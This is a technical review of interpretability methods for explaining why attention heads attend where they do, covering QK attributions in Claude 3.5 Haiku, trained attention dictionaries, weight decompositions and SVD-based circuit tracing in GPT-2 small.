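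The trace also covers an earlier step, because information about "Aunt" has to reach "Sally" before the model can represent it as an aunt's name. Many edges run from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally", and most of them connect an "Aunt" feature to a feature for "the last token was Aunt". The same few heads carry nearly all of the strong edges. These heads' attention scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding a name" features on the key side, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.".

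Kamath and colleagues leave out positional information, though they acknowledge that it is probably important in this case. If a text mentions both "Mr. Smith" and "Aunt Sally", the pair of "first name" and "title" features fits both titles, but "Sally" should attend to the one directly before it. The features they found explain why "Sally" attends to a title, but not how the head selects the right one when there are several.

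### Two matches at once in "Aunt Mary Sue"

The made-up table in the previous section is based on a variant of the "Aunt Sally" prompt, in which the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text stops after the second "Aunt Mary". The model completes the name with "Sue". In the table, "Mary" matches "token after Mary", and the aunt-or-uncle features match each other. Both matches also appear in the real QK attributions, where the cross terms contribute little.

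The full list contains more than these two matches. For example, the query-side bias interacts with general name features on the key side, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is. Kamath and colleagues call their picture of two matches "a dramatic oversimplification". They report no steering experiment for this prompt, so although both matches contribute to the score, we don't know whether the model needs both to output "Sue".

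The match between "Mary" and "token after Mary" is typical of heads that copy literally. In *HeadVis*, a tool for studying attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a looser kind of match in the same model. In a rhyming text, a head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The top query-side feature represents an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the top key-side feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break just as it would for a literal repetition. The head therefore differs from an ordinary induction head only in what counts as a match. Attribution through the OV circuit alone could not have revealed this difference.

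### The opposite of "petit"

Haiku completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The original graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness. Ameisen and colleagues guessed that certain "opposite heads" reverse the meaning of what they copy, but they could not confirm this or explain what would activate such heads on this prompt.

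Head loadings showed that a small group of heads carries the edges from "small" to "large". The QK attributions suggested at least two mechanisms in these heads. The features involved included "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in the queries, the model's prediction of "grand" fell sharply, and it began to predict "petit" itself and similar words, such as "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak). Suppressing the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

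The replacement words kept the topic and the language and lost only the reversal. If the intervention had merely disrupted the model, we might expect unrelated words or a loss of French. This supports the view that the "opposite" features direct attention to the adjective, and that the heads reverse its meaning as they copy it.

Draye and colleagues studied the English prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" in their two versions of GPT-2. In the version with sparse attention, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution between the features for "large" and the output "small". Reaching 80% in the ordinary version took more than forty heads. Of all the features in the whole graph, those for quoted text had the most influence on the queries of the five heads, and those for "opposite" and "large" had the most influence on the keys.

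Draye and colleagues say that this agrees with the result from Haiku, but it agrees only partly, because the "opposite" features that mattered in Haiku were on the query side. Both models appear to use attention heads to turn an adjective into its opposite, but they seem to direct those heads differently. The number of heads in ordinary GPT-2 also suggests that the short lists from Haiku may not be typical of other models.

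### Choosing the right answer

In the multiple-choice question about World War II, the right option is (B) 1945. Before they had QK attributions, the team at Anthropic had a hypothesis with four steps about how the model finds it:

1. The model copies information about the letter "B" to "1945".
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active on "1945".
3. At the end of the prompt, a head finds this feature and copies the information about "B".
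4. That information leads later heads to attend to the letter "B" itself.

A fairly small group of heads carried the edges from option B to the answer. Two interactions stood out in their attention scores, both with "correct answer" features on the key side. One was with the query-side bias, which gives the heads some tendency to attend to correct answers at all times. The other was with a query-side feature that Luger and colleagues later described as representing being about to answer a multiple-choice question. This interaction strengthens the tendency when the prompt asks such a question.

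To test this mechanism, Kamath and colleagues changed the "correct answer" features in the keys of these heads, on all the tokens from the content of one option up to the content of the next. They first suppressed the features on option B, then suppressed them on B while adding them to A, and finally suppressed them on B while adding them to C. They report that these interventions changed the model's answer and validated the mechanism.

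The original graph was consistent with both this mechanism and a tendency to pick the middle option. The interventions show that Haiku's attention depends at least partly on which option it has marked as correct.

The trace does not explain how the model knows that 1945 is correct. In the graph, the "correct answer" features arise from two groups of features. One group represents 1945 as the end of World War II and is active on the same token, and the other represents the end of the war and is active on the question. Kamath and colleagues could not trace the connection from the question to the option any further because error nodes accounted for the inputs from other positions.

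### Checking whether a statement is true

Haiku answers "Yes" to "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by recalling the colour of bananas and comparing it with the colour in the question.

The answer "Yes" traced back to "correct answer" features, and from there to a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" traced back to features for false statements about equalities, and then to a feature for discordant statements. Each chain was active only on its own prompt. One step further back, however, both chains led to a similar mixture of features on "banana", including fairly general noun features. The mixture varied slightly between the prompts, but the differences didn't explain why it would signal a plausible property in one case and a discordant statement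 in the other.

The difference was in the heads. One set, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, carried the edge from "banana" when the colour was yellow. Another set, the discordance heads, carried it when the colour was red. Both attend from the colour word back to "banana", but their scores respond to the pair in opposite ways:

| Query-side feature | Key-side feature | Effect on the concordance heads' score | Effect on the discordance heads' score |
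|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Banana | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Red | Banana | Lowers it | Raises it |

Which head attends then determines what information is passed on. The OV circuits of the concordance heads turn features of the banana into the feature for a plausible property, while those of the discordance heads turn them into the feature for a discordant statement. In this case the QK circuit performs the comparison as well as selecting a position to copy from, and a graph with frozen attention would treat the result as given.

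To test this, Kamath and colleagues used the prompt with "yellow", suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of both sets of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate intervention strengths. They also scaled the outputs of individual heads. A single head of either kind could reverse the answer, and scaling several together had a stronger effect.

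Changing the answer from "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing it from "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. For example, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without doing the multiplication, because the number is far too large. The experiments are consistent with this idea but do not test it directly, because nobody has identified the separate aspects that the heads would check.

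The same heads appear in arithmetic, where Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". The heads attend from "23" to the second number in the sum. The query-side features represent numbers separated by an interval of 5, and the key-side features represent "5" or "6". With "5", the interaction raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, and with "6" it does the opposite. The model seems to identify 18 and 23 as part of a sequence that goes up in fives and to check whether the second number in the sum fits.

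Kamath and colleagues saw no clear signs in either example that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one in the question. This doesn't rule out that it does so, because the calculation could have taken place in an error node or in an MLP whose attributions were hard to interpret. They also don't describe a steering experiment for the arithmetic prompts.

The eigenvalues of the heads' QK matrices support the general picture. If a vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a QK matrix, meaning that the matrix only stretches or flips it, then the score of $v$ with itself is its squared length times the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue makes the head attend to key positions that contain the same thing as the query position, and a negative one makes it avoid them. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative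 in the discordance heads. This result comes from the weights alone, so it does not depend on the choice of SAE or the wording of the banana question.

The rest of the evidence comes from a few prompts that Kamath and colleagues chose. They present the cases as first attempts and do not report how often the method fails to give a clear answer. They name heads for what the heads do on these prompts, but a head may well have other roles elsewhere. The scores also explain only why a position attracted attention, while a full account may depend on why other positions did not. The method produces negative terms and terms for other positions, but someone has to look through them by hand.

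### Public tools

Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights are not public, so open-source tools matter for checking the method. In 2025 Kamath and colleagues invited others to extend the public attribution graph software to cover attention, and it was partly extended in 2026.

The standard library for attribution graphs, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), supports open models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The documentation for version 0.5.0 describes attributions among transcoder features, error nodes, input tokens and outputs, but does not mention head loadings or QK attributions. The library's updates in April 2026 added support for another type of transcoder but did not change how it handles attention.

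OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, has gone further by replacing the attention layers too. In February 2026 the team introduced "complete replacement models", which it lists among the methods in its open-source library, *Llamascopium*. These models use transcoders to replace the MLPs and Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) to replace the attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lorsa, which consists of thousands of small attention heads. Only a few of these heads are active at a time, and each writes in a single direction.

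Neuronpedia's Qwen graphs with attention nodes, added in April 2026, come from these models. Selecting an attention node shows the top feature pairs and the totals for single features (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). This is the closest public counterpart to the method of Kamath and colleagues. However, Lorsa learns its own query and key weights, so the pairs explain the attention of the replacement heads, which may attend for different reasons than the original heads do.

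Luger and colleagues released part of *HeadVis* in May 2026. Anthropic's internal version computes QK attributions for any pair of positions on request. The public release contains the interface and a specification for its server, but users have to write the server. An online demonstration includes stored attributions for a few of the published examples from Haiku. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiments on an open model's original heads therefore has to supply the features and the attribution code.

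## Training features on the query-key interaction itself

The QK attributions described so far use features that researchers trained for another purpose. A sparse autoencoder's loss weights reconstruction errors equally in every direction, but an attention head is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. The autoencoder can therefore learn features that greatly reduce its loss without affecting where any head attends, and it can miss distinctions that matter to a head because they are too small. Several groups have tried to train features on attention itself, with mixed results.

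### Variation that doesn't affect attention

Some of what an autoencoder reconstructs has no effect on a head's attention scores, because each head does not use most dimensions of the residual stream. This is a good reason to doubt the features when studying one head, but a weaker one when studying a whole layer of GPT-2 small, because its 12 heads use 64 dimensions each and could together use all 768.

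Other variation changes the score but hardly changes the attention weight. Suppose a GPT-2 small head scores two key positions at 40 and 0. After division by 8 and the softmax, the second position gets about 0.7% of the attention. If its score falls to −16, it gets 0.1%. But if both positions score 40 and one of them falls by the same 16 points, its share drops from 50% to 12%. A loss that measures errors in queries and keys can penalize both changes equally, even though most positions in a long text are like the second position in the first example, which already gets very little attention.

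In 2024 Wynroe and Sharkey compared the two kinds of training on GPT-2 small. Dictionaries trained to reconstruct queries and keys directly needed about 16,000 features to reproduce attention patterns as accurately as 2,400 features trained on the patterns. They hadn't tuned the larger dictionaries carefully, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that much of the variation in queries and keys has little to do with attention.

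### A sparse mask over feature pairs

Wynroe and Sharkey's method has two stages. In the first, they train one dictionary for queries and another for keys. Each dictionary encodes the normalised residual stream as a few active features and uses them to predict the queries or keys of all the heads in the layer. The predicted queries and keys give a predicted attention pattern. The main loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between this pattern and the real one, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. Errors in low scores therefore matter little, as long as the softmax makes those scores negligible.

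They also kept a smaller penalty for errors in the queries and keys themselves. One reason is that rotating both vectors together doesn't change their dot product, so a loss on the pattern alone would not penalize queries and keys that are rotated versions of the real ones. The penalty also made early training more stable.

The first stage gives a compact set of features on each side but doesn't show which of them interact. Let $u_i$ be the activation of query feature $i$, $v_j$ the activation of key feature $j$, and $M^h_{ij}$ the dot product of their decoder directions in head $h$. In the second stage, Wynroe and Sharkey give every entry of this table a learnable multiplier $m^h_{ij}$, which starts at 1. Leaving out bias terms, the predicted score is

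$$\hat{s}^{\,h}_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} u_i\, m^h_{ij} M^h_{ij}\, v_j$$

Training minimises the same KL divergence plus a penalty on the multipliers. The penalty grows with the square root of a multiplier's size, so lowering one from 0.01 to zero reduces the penalty much more than lowering another from 1 to 0.99. This pushes small multipliers to zero. The feature pairs whose multipliers remain nonzero are the ones the layer needs to attend where it does. Kamath and colleagues, who cite this work as a predecessor, do not use such a mask.

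Wynroe and Sharkey applied the method to layers 2, 6 and 10, with 2,400 features in each dictionary. Between 14 and 20 features were active at a time on each side. The full table for 12 heads has about 69 million entries, and the mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000. With the reconstructed patterns inserted, the model recovered almost all of the performance it lost when the patterns were removed altogether. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, though, because removing attention patterns hurts the model less than removing other components does.

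Dead features also inflate the 99.9% figure. Between 80% and 95% of the features stopped activating on any input during training, and the mask can remove every pair that includes one of these dead features without changing the attention scores. Among pairs of live features, it removed 80–90%, a five- to tenfold reduction, but each live feature still interacts with a fair number of others.

Many of the surviving pairs make sense. One pairs a query feature for months with a key feature for numbers that could be the day. The same pair contributed most to attention on names in heads 0 and 7 of layer 10, although earlier researchers had found that one of these heads copies names and the other suppresses copying. The pair therefore explains where both heads attend, but not how they use the name. Another query feature, active on titles, interacts with the same "name" feature on the key side, so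 several query features in a layer can separately direct attention to a name.

Some query features were active on a large share of all tokens, which is usually a bad sign in a sparse dictionary. One of the densest interacted strongly with a key feature that is active only on the special token at the start of the text. Heads often attend to that token when they have nothing useful to copy, so the query feature may work as an off switch, which a model would need often. Wynroe and Sharkey found many other features and pairs hard to interpret, and thought their dictionaries could probably have been trained better.

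### QK diagonalization

In a stricter approach, which Jermyn and colleagues call QK diagonalization, the first query feature can interact only with the first key feature, the second with the second, and so on. The table of interactions then has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, so researchers don't have to search it for important pairs.

The method takes the queries and keys of one head and passes them through separate encoders. In the rank-one version, each encoder produces one number per feature, $f_i(q)$ for the query and $g_i(k)$ for the key. In the high-rank version, it produces a short vector per feature, $F_i(q)$ or $G_i(k)$, and a dot product compares the two:

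$$\hat{s}_{qk} = \sum_i f_i(q)\, g_i(k) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat{s}_{qk} = \sum_i F_i(q)^\top G_i(k)$$

The sum goes through the softmax, and the training loss is the mean squared error between the resulting attention pattern and the head's own. Jermyn and colleagues add sparsity penalties on the query activations, the key activations and their products. They also penalize negative inputs to the features, which stops features from dying. They tried a variant without the softmax, in which the features predict the attention pattern directly. In a multi-head variant, they trained on all the heads in a layer together. Each feature can then read from the queries and keys of several heads, and a learned weight matrix sets how much it adds to each head's scores.

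The rank-one version did not work well. Jermyn and colleagues wanted a normalised error of about 0.25 or less with far fewer active features than the head has dimensions, and they had trouble finding any set-up that achieved both. On the usual normalisation, always predicting the average would give an error of 1. The limit on active features is essential because a head with 64 dimensions already computes its score as a sum of 64 products, one for each coordinate of the query and key, so an explanation with about 64 active features would be no simpler than the head.

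In almost every variation, nearly all of the contribution to the attention scores came from about 1,000 features, all of them induction features. Unlike with an autoencoder, adding more features did not reduce the error at a given level of sparsity. In the single-head experiments, most of the other features died or hardly ever activated. In the multi-head experiments, they stayed active but cancelled out, with half raising scores and half lowering them, unless the team restricted the signs of the head weights. This is puzzling because the sparsity penalties should have removed features that contribute nothing.

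The induction features were usually easy to interpret, and often more abstract than a match between identical tokens. Some matched surnames, others syllables in words that start with C or K, and others words for directions. Induction may also suit matched pairs best, since "the current token is X" on the query side has one natural partner on the key side, "the previous token was X". The two query features that Wynroe and Sharkey found for attending to names fit less well, because a diagonal table has to merge them into one feature or store the "name" feature twice.

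### Wrong architecture or poor training

Jermyn and colleagues suggested that either a reasonable number of rank-one features cannot represent how heads form attention patterns, or such features can but were not found in training. They leaned towards the first explanation and turned to the high-rank version, but warned that all of this was preliminary.

The failure to improve with more features fits the first explanation, as does a comparison with Wynroe and Sharkey, who also trained on attention patterns but allowed any query feature to interact with any key feature. With 14 to 20 active features on each side, their scores could combine 196 to 400 products before masking, whereas a diagonal model with 20 active features has at most 20. The two teams measured error differently, so this comparison is inconclusive. Similarly, when He and colleagues trained Lorsa, its performance dropped considerably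 as they reduced the number of query and key dimensions. They took this as a sign that a single unit of attention may need several dimensions.

Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that shows why this might be. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities and saying that all are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the country's own cities. On average, a country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with those of other cities. Rank-one features would probably need a separate pair for each country to represent this behavior, even though it can be described as a single rule, "avoid places that belong with this one." Luger and colleagues add that the rule accounts for only part of what the head does with places.

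High-rank features also allow a trivial solution, because a single 64-dimensional feature can reproduce a 64-dimensional head exactly without explaining it. The approach is useful only if a few dimensions per feature are enough. Luger and colleagues, some of whom worked on QK diagonalization, wrote in May 2026 that perhaps most attention features need only two to six dimensions, but some may need nearly as many as a whole head. They suspect that sums of rank-one heads cannot approximate every real head well. *HeadVis* still computes its QK attributions from a dictionary of 10 million features that was not trained on attention scores.

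### Features spread over several heads

Everything above assumes that it makes sense to explain a head, or at least its score. Jermyn and colleagues tested this assumption with their multi-token transcoders, which take the attention patterns from the original model. The transcoders therefore can't explain why a head attends where it does, but the mixture of patterns behind each feature shows whether that feature relies on one head or several.

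The team trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns, such as one that attends to whatever breaks a repeating sequence, like a 2 in a long list of 1s. For comparison, the team trained versions that limited each feature to a single head. These needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The single-head features also looked worse and much more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens.

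Jermyn and colleagues call this a moderate update towards attention superposition, the hypothesis that models spread attention features over several heads and pack several features into each head. A feature that can mix patterns freely has more parameters to fit with, so we would expect some advantage whether or not the model uses attention superposition. The unrelated tokens are harder to explain by the extra parameters. We would expect them if tying a feature to one head forces it to take on that head's other behaviours too.

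Features may also be spread over layers. The team trained one SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together and compared it with separate SAEs for each layer. The joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features for the same error. But the residual stream carries much of the same information through both layers, so a joint SAE can save features by encoding that information once, even if the heads use it for unrelated purposes.

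If attention features are spread across heads, explaining one head at a time can mislead even when every attribution is exact. Suppose one head attends to names and dates, another attends to names and brackets, and each writes half of the signal that a later layer needs. Only names then supply the full signal. The first head's feature pairs would mix names with dates, and the second's would mix names with brackets, so neither list would show that the heads jointly pick out names. Adding up head loadings would help identify the heads involved, but one would still have to compare their scores.

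The opposite problem, several behaviours in one head, is better documented. Luger and colleagues found a head in Haiku that attends from one line break to an earlier one, between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and between the parts of a long word. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. They report no confirmed case in a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to see in any single head but clear when several are examined together. In Lorsa, He and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the units are spread over several original heads, but this doesn't show that the original heads are hard to understand individually.

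### Decomposing the weights instead

Sharkey later worked on a method that splits up a model's weights rather than its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent reads one direction of the residual stream and writes to the queries or keys of every head in the layer, so it can span heads. If $v_c$ is the direction that subcomponent $c$ reads and $u^h_c$ is what it writes in head $h$, the score is

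$$s^h_{qk} = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c^\top x_q)\,\big(u_c^{h\top} u_{c'}^{h}\big)\,(v_{c'}^\top x_k)$$

where $c$ runs over the query subcomponents and $c'$ over the key subcomponents. The equation is exact if the sums include the remainders. (The model also rotates its queries and keys, so the middle factor depends on the distance between the positions.)

Many sets of rank-one matrices add up to the same weights, so the training favours a set in which the model needs as few of these subcomponents as possible on any given input. A second network estimates which subcomponents are needed at each position. The training then switches off the others, fully or partly, and penalises any change in the model's final output. How much of each to switch off is sometimes random and sometimes chosen by an optimiser to make that change as large as possible. Like Wynroe and Sharkey's loss, this penalty ignores low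 scores that the softmax makes irrelevant, but it also ignores changes in attention that don't affect the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. In the second layer, which has six heads, only 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents remained in use. This gives 720 pairs for the entire layer, few enough to plot in one figure.

One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active almost everywhere, together make heads attend to recent tokens. When the team removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any of the other query subcomponents had no distinguishable effect on average attention at these distances. This is good evidence of a behaviour shared between heads, and much better evidence than the finding that most subcomponents have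 sizeable weights in several heads. But it isn't the example Luger and colleagues are looking for, because one of the heads is easy to recognise as a previous-token head on its own.

A more selective query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with a key subcomponent for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it", mainly in one head and less in a second. The model usually needs the query subcomponent after "it" or "there", but not after "he" or "they", which fits a detector for phrases like "it is" and "there are". The detector is crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

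The decomposition loses some of the model's ability. With only the subcomponents that the second network predicts are necessary, the prediction loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The output also stays only moderately close to the original when an optimiser searches for the most damaging combination of subcomponents for 20 steps, and it breaks down completely by 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues studied three attention behaviours in one layer, none as complex as choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

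Two other projects apply similar expansions. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) factorises the weights of GPT-2 small through a layer of sparse units and splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of these units. The reconstruction error for the query, key and value weights, weighted by the model's actual activations, is below 4% in every layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses dictionary features and computes a coefficient for every pair in advance. In an example with two positions, one pair interacts much more strongly than all the others, so a dictionary that was not built around attention can sometimes give a short explanation too.

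## Splitting an attention score along the singular vectors of the QK matrix

Every method so far splits a score into trained features or subcomponents, so the result depends partly on the training. The singular value decomposition (SVD) instead takes its directions from the head's QK matrix. It needs no data and very little computation, and in GPT-2 small it gives at most 64 terms per score rather than thousands. It is less clear whether those terms correspond to anything the model represents.

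### One term for each pair of singular vectors

The SVD writes a QK matrix of rank $r$ as a sum of $r$ rank-one matrices:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{n=1}^{r} \sigma_n\, u_n v_n^\top$$

Each $u_n$ is a direction on the query side and $v_n$ is its partner on the key side. All of these vectors have length 1. The $u_n$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_n$. The singular values $\sigma_n$ are positive and run from largest to smallest. Of all pairs of unit vectors, $u_1$ and $v_1$ produce the highest score. Among the pairs at right angles to those two, $u_2$ and $v_2$ produce the highest, and so on down the list. Substituting the sum into the formula for the score gives

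$$s_{qk} = \sum_{n=1}^{r} (x_q^\top u_n)\;\sigma_n\;(v_n^\top x_k)$$

Each term is the product of the query position's component along $u_n$, the singular value, and the key position's component along $v_n$. Each query-side direction interacts only with its paired key-side direction, so the table of interactions is diagonal. Jermyn and colleagues tried to achieve this by training. There is no error term, because everything outside these directions adds exactly zero to the score.

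*Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip et al., 2024) explains why singular vectors are a better choice than the 64 coordinates of the query and key, although both split the score exactly. For any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $A$, the query weights $W_Q$ can be replaced with $A^\top W_Q$ and the key weights $W_K$ with $A^{-1}W_K$. This changes the coordinates of the queries and keys, but $A$ cancels in the product, so the QK matrix and every score stay the same. The singular vectors depend only on the QK matrix, so they stay the same too. If no two singular values are equal, the singular vectors are unique except that the signs of $u_n$ and $v_n$ can be flipped together.

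The SVD does not necessarily give the same account of a score as a list of feature pairs. Take the invented "Aunt Mary Sue" example, with its two large matches and one small cross term, and suppose that the feature directions on each side have length 1 and are at right angles. Without the bias and error terms, the score splits as follows:

| Way of splitting | Terms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of features | 3.0, 1.6, 0.4, 0 | 5.0 |
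| Pairs of singular vectors | 4.3, 0.7 | 5.0 |

Both rows are exact, but the small cross term rotates $u_1$ 12 degrees away from "Mary" and $v_1$ 15 degrees away from "token after Mary", both towards the aunt-or-uncle features. The top singular vector pair therefore also captures much of the aunt-or-uncle match. Someone who saw only the second row might wrongly conclude that a single match supplies 86% of the score.

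### Separating signal from noise

In 2024, Franco and Crovella used the SVD to trace circuits. They start from what they call the sparse decomposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if a head's task is to detect something in a small subspace at the query position and something in a small subspace at the key position, only a few terms in the sum should be large when both are present.

In practice they usually saw a few large positive terms among many others of either sign. To decide which terms to keep, they define the noise as the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. Suppose a head has six terms: 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The last four add up to −1, and adding the 6 would make the sum positive, so those four are the noise and 9 and 6 are the signal. The signal terms are always positive and add up to at least the full score. Here they add up to 15, and the full score is 14.

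However, a score may not be sparse even if few terms remain. Suppose that 34 of a head's 64 terms are +1 and the other 30 are −1, for a score of 4. The rule then classes 60 terms as noise and keeps four, although all 64 are the same size. The rule keeps few terms in any basis where positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the count needs to be compared with counts in other bases.

Having chosen a set $S$ of terms, Franco and Crovella project the query position's vector onto the directions $u_n$ in that set and the key position's vector onto the matching $v_n$. What remains in each vector is the part that they hold responsible for the score. To find out where it came from, they apply the same idea to the output $o$ of each earlier head. Its contribution on the query side is

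$$c = \sum_{n \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_n}\; u_n^\top o$$

and the formula for the key side has $v_n$ in place of $u_n$. The square root shares the singular value equally between the two sides. They choose the sign of each $u_n$ so that the query position's vector has a positive projection on it, and they rescale $o$ by the divisor that the normalisation layer used at that position.

This contribution is an estimate because it leaves out how far the key position's vector $x_k$ extends along each $v_n$. The exact direct effect of $o$ on the score is $\sum_n (o^\top u_n)\,\sigma_n\,(v_n^\top x_k)$. The estimate weights two directions with the same singular value equally, even if the key position matches one of them ten times as strongly. The contributions are useful for ranking earlier heads, but they are not shares of the attention score.

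### Tracing the indirect object circuit

Franco and Crovella tested the method on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, the task from Kissane and colleagues' study. The model has to supply the name that occurs only once in the prompt. Franco and Crovella used 256 prompts, built from 15 templates and 106 names. They analysed a head only when it gave more than half of its attention to one key position other than the first token.

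The noise rule typically kept at most 20 of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. The number varied by head, consistent with earlier findings about the heads. Head 4.11 (head 11 in layer 4, counting from zero) attends to the previous token and mostly used a single direction. Head 8.6, which helps later heads avoid the repeated name, consistently used about six. Head 3.0 attends to an earlier copy of the current token and used a broad set of directions, as one would expect of a head that compares whole tokens. When these heads were not attending to a position, they used a different but equally consistent set of directions. The counts were also low on 256 snippets of ordinary text, so the low counts are not specific to this task.

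When Franco and Crovella used all 64 directions, many heads in the middle layers appeared to contribute to the name-copying heads 9.9 and 10.0, and the known connections did not stand out. When they used only the selected directions, head 8.6 stood out for both name-copying heads, and the known contributors 7.3 and 7.9 also appeared for head 9.9. However, they used the same approximate formula in both cases, so the comparison does not show how well computing the exact effect would have worked without selection.

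The trace of the whole circuit began with three name-copying heads and kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied at least 70% of the contributions at each position. This step was then repeated for every earlier head that was itself attending strongly to one position. The most frequent connections involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 previously known heads that the trace could have reached, for a precision of 52% and a recall of 69%. Some of the ten extra heads may be real discoveries. For example, head 2.8 attends to the verb ("gave") and contributes to both 4.11 and 8.6, a role that earlier work had not described.

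Interventions provide better evidence than agreement with an incomplete list. Franco and Crovella removed or doubled the signal in one head's output that another head reads, and measured how much the model preferred the right name to the repeated one. Removing a signal usually weakened this preference and doubling it usually strengthened it. As a control, they made the same changes along an equal number of the head's other singular vectors, chosen at random. The edits typically changed the length of the residual vector by less than 1%.

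There were exceptions, such as head 9.6, where removing some of the incoming signals lowered the attention score, as intended, but improved the model's answer. So we can explain a score correctly without knowing how it affects the output. The method also ignores MLPs and considers only positive terms, although Franco and Crovella saw that large negative terms help keep a head from attending. They suspected that their noise rule kept too many directions. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), they replaced the raw score with relative attention, which compares a key position with the others.

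### What single directions do

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied the same circuit using the weights rather than a prompt. Four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, including 8.6, steer the name-copying heads away from the repeated name. One can measure how well an earlier head's output matches what a later head reads by multiplying their weight matrices and dividing the size of the product by the sizes of the two factors. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs when the whole matrices were used.

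The results became much clearer when Merullo and colleagues split the OV matrix of each inhibition head into its 64 rank-one terms. One term in head 8.6 matched the QK matrix of head 9.9 with a score five standard deviations above the average of the other terms. The researchers found similar channels of one or two dimensions where an earlier head affects a later head's queries or values, but not in the case they examined where it affects the keys.

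These channels affect the model's behavior. Merullo and colleagues measured how much more head 9.9 attends to the correct name than to the repeated one. Removing one term from one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although head 7.3 had little effect. They also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with multiples of a single direction, which for head 8.10 was enough to switch head 9.9's attention from one name to the other. The direction appears to encode which name to avoid by order of appearance, such as the first, and it works whatever the names are.

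The same directions affect how GPT-2 small handles lists. In the Laundry List task, the prompt names several objects and then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. Merullo and colleagues set three directions of the inhibition heads according to the position of the right answer. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects, and to about 51% with eight, which is roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. Because they used the answer's position to choose the setting, the improvement shows that these directions control which object the model copies, but not that the model had computed which object was missing.

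Most of these directions came from the OV matrices of the heads that write the signal. They support the idea that heads communicate through a few dimensions, but they are only indirect evidence about the singular vectors of the QK matrices that read the signal. Merullo and colleagues chose one or two directions by hand for each head, whereas Franco and Crovella found that the relevant directions depend on the input.

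*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) decomposes the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, gives every singular direction a weight between 0 and 1, and trains the weights to keep the model's output close to the original while using as few directions as possible. On indirect object identification, keeping about 9% of the directions gave an exact-match rate of 77%, though accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. On a task that involves comparing numbers, keeping about 5% gave an exact-match rate of only 33%.

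Several of the surviving directions in head 9.6 seem to have distinct functions. One separates names from words for actions, with average projections of +3.5 for names such as "Mary" and "Kevin" and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave". Another responds to names generally and tends to be stronger at their first mention. A third responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token as to any later one. These descriptions come from reading a limited set of prompts. They also assume that singular directions correspond to meaningful and causally relevant operations, an assumption that Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge "lacks formal justification".

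In vision models, each token is an image patch, so one can highlight the patches that match each side of a singular vector pair. Pan and colleagues did this for the images that produced the highest scores. In one pair, an animal's face matches the query side and its eyes, nose and mouth match the key side. In another, a fish matches the query side and the person holding it matches the key side.

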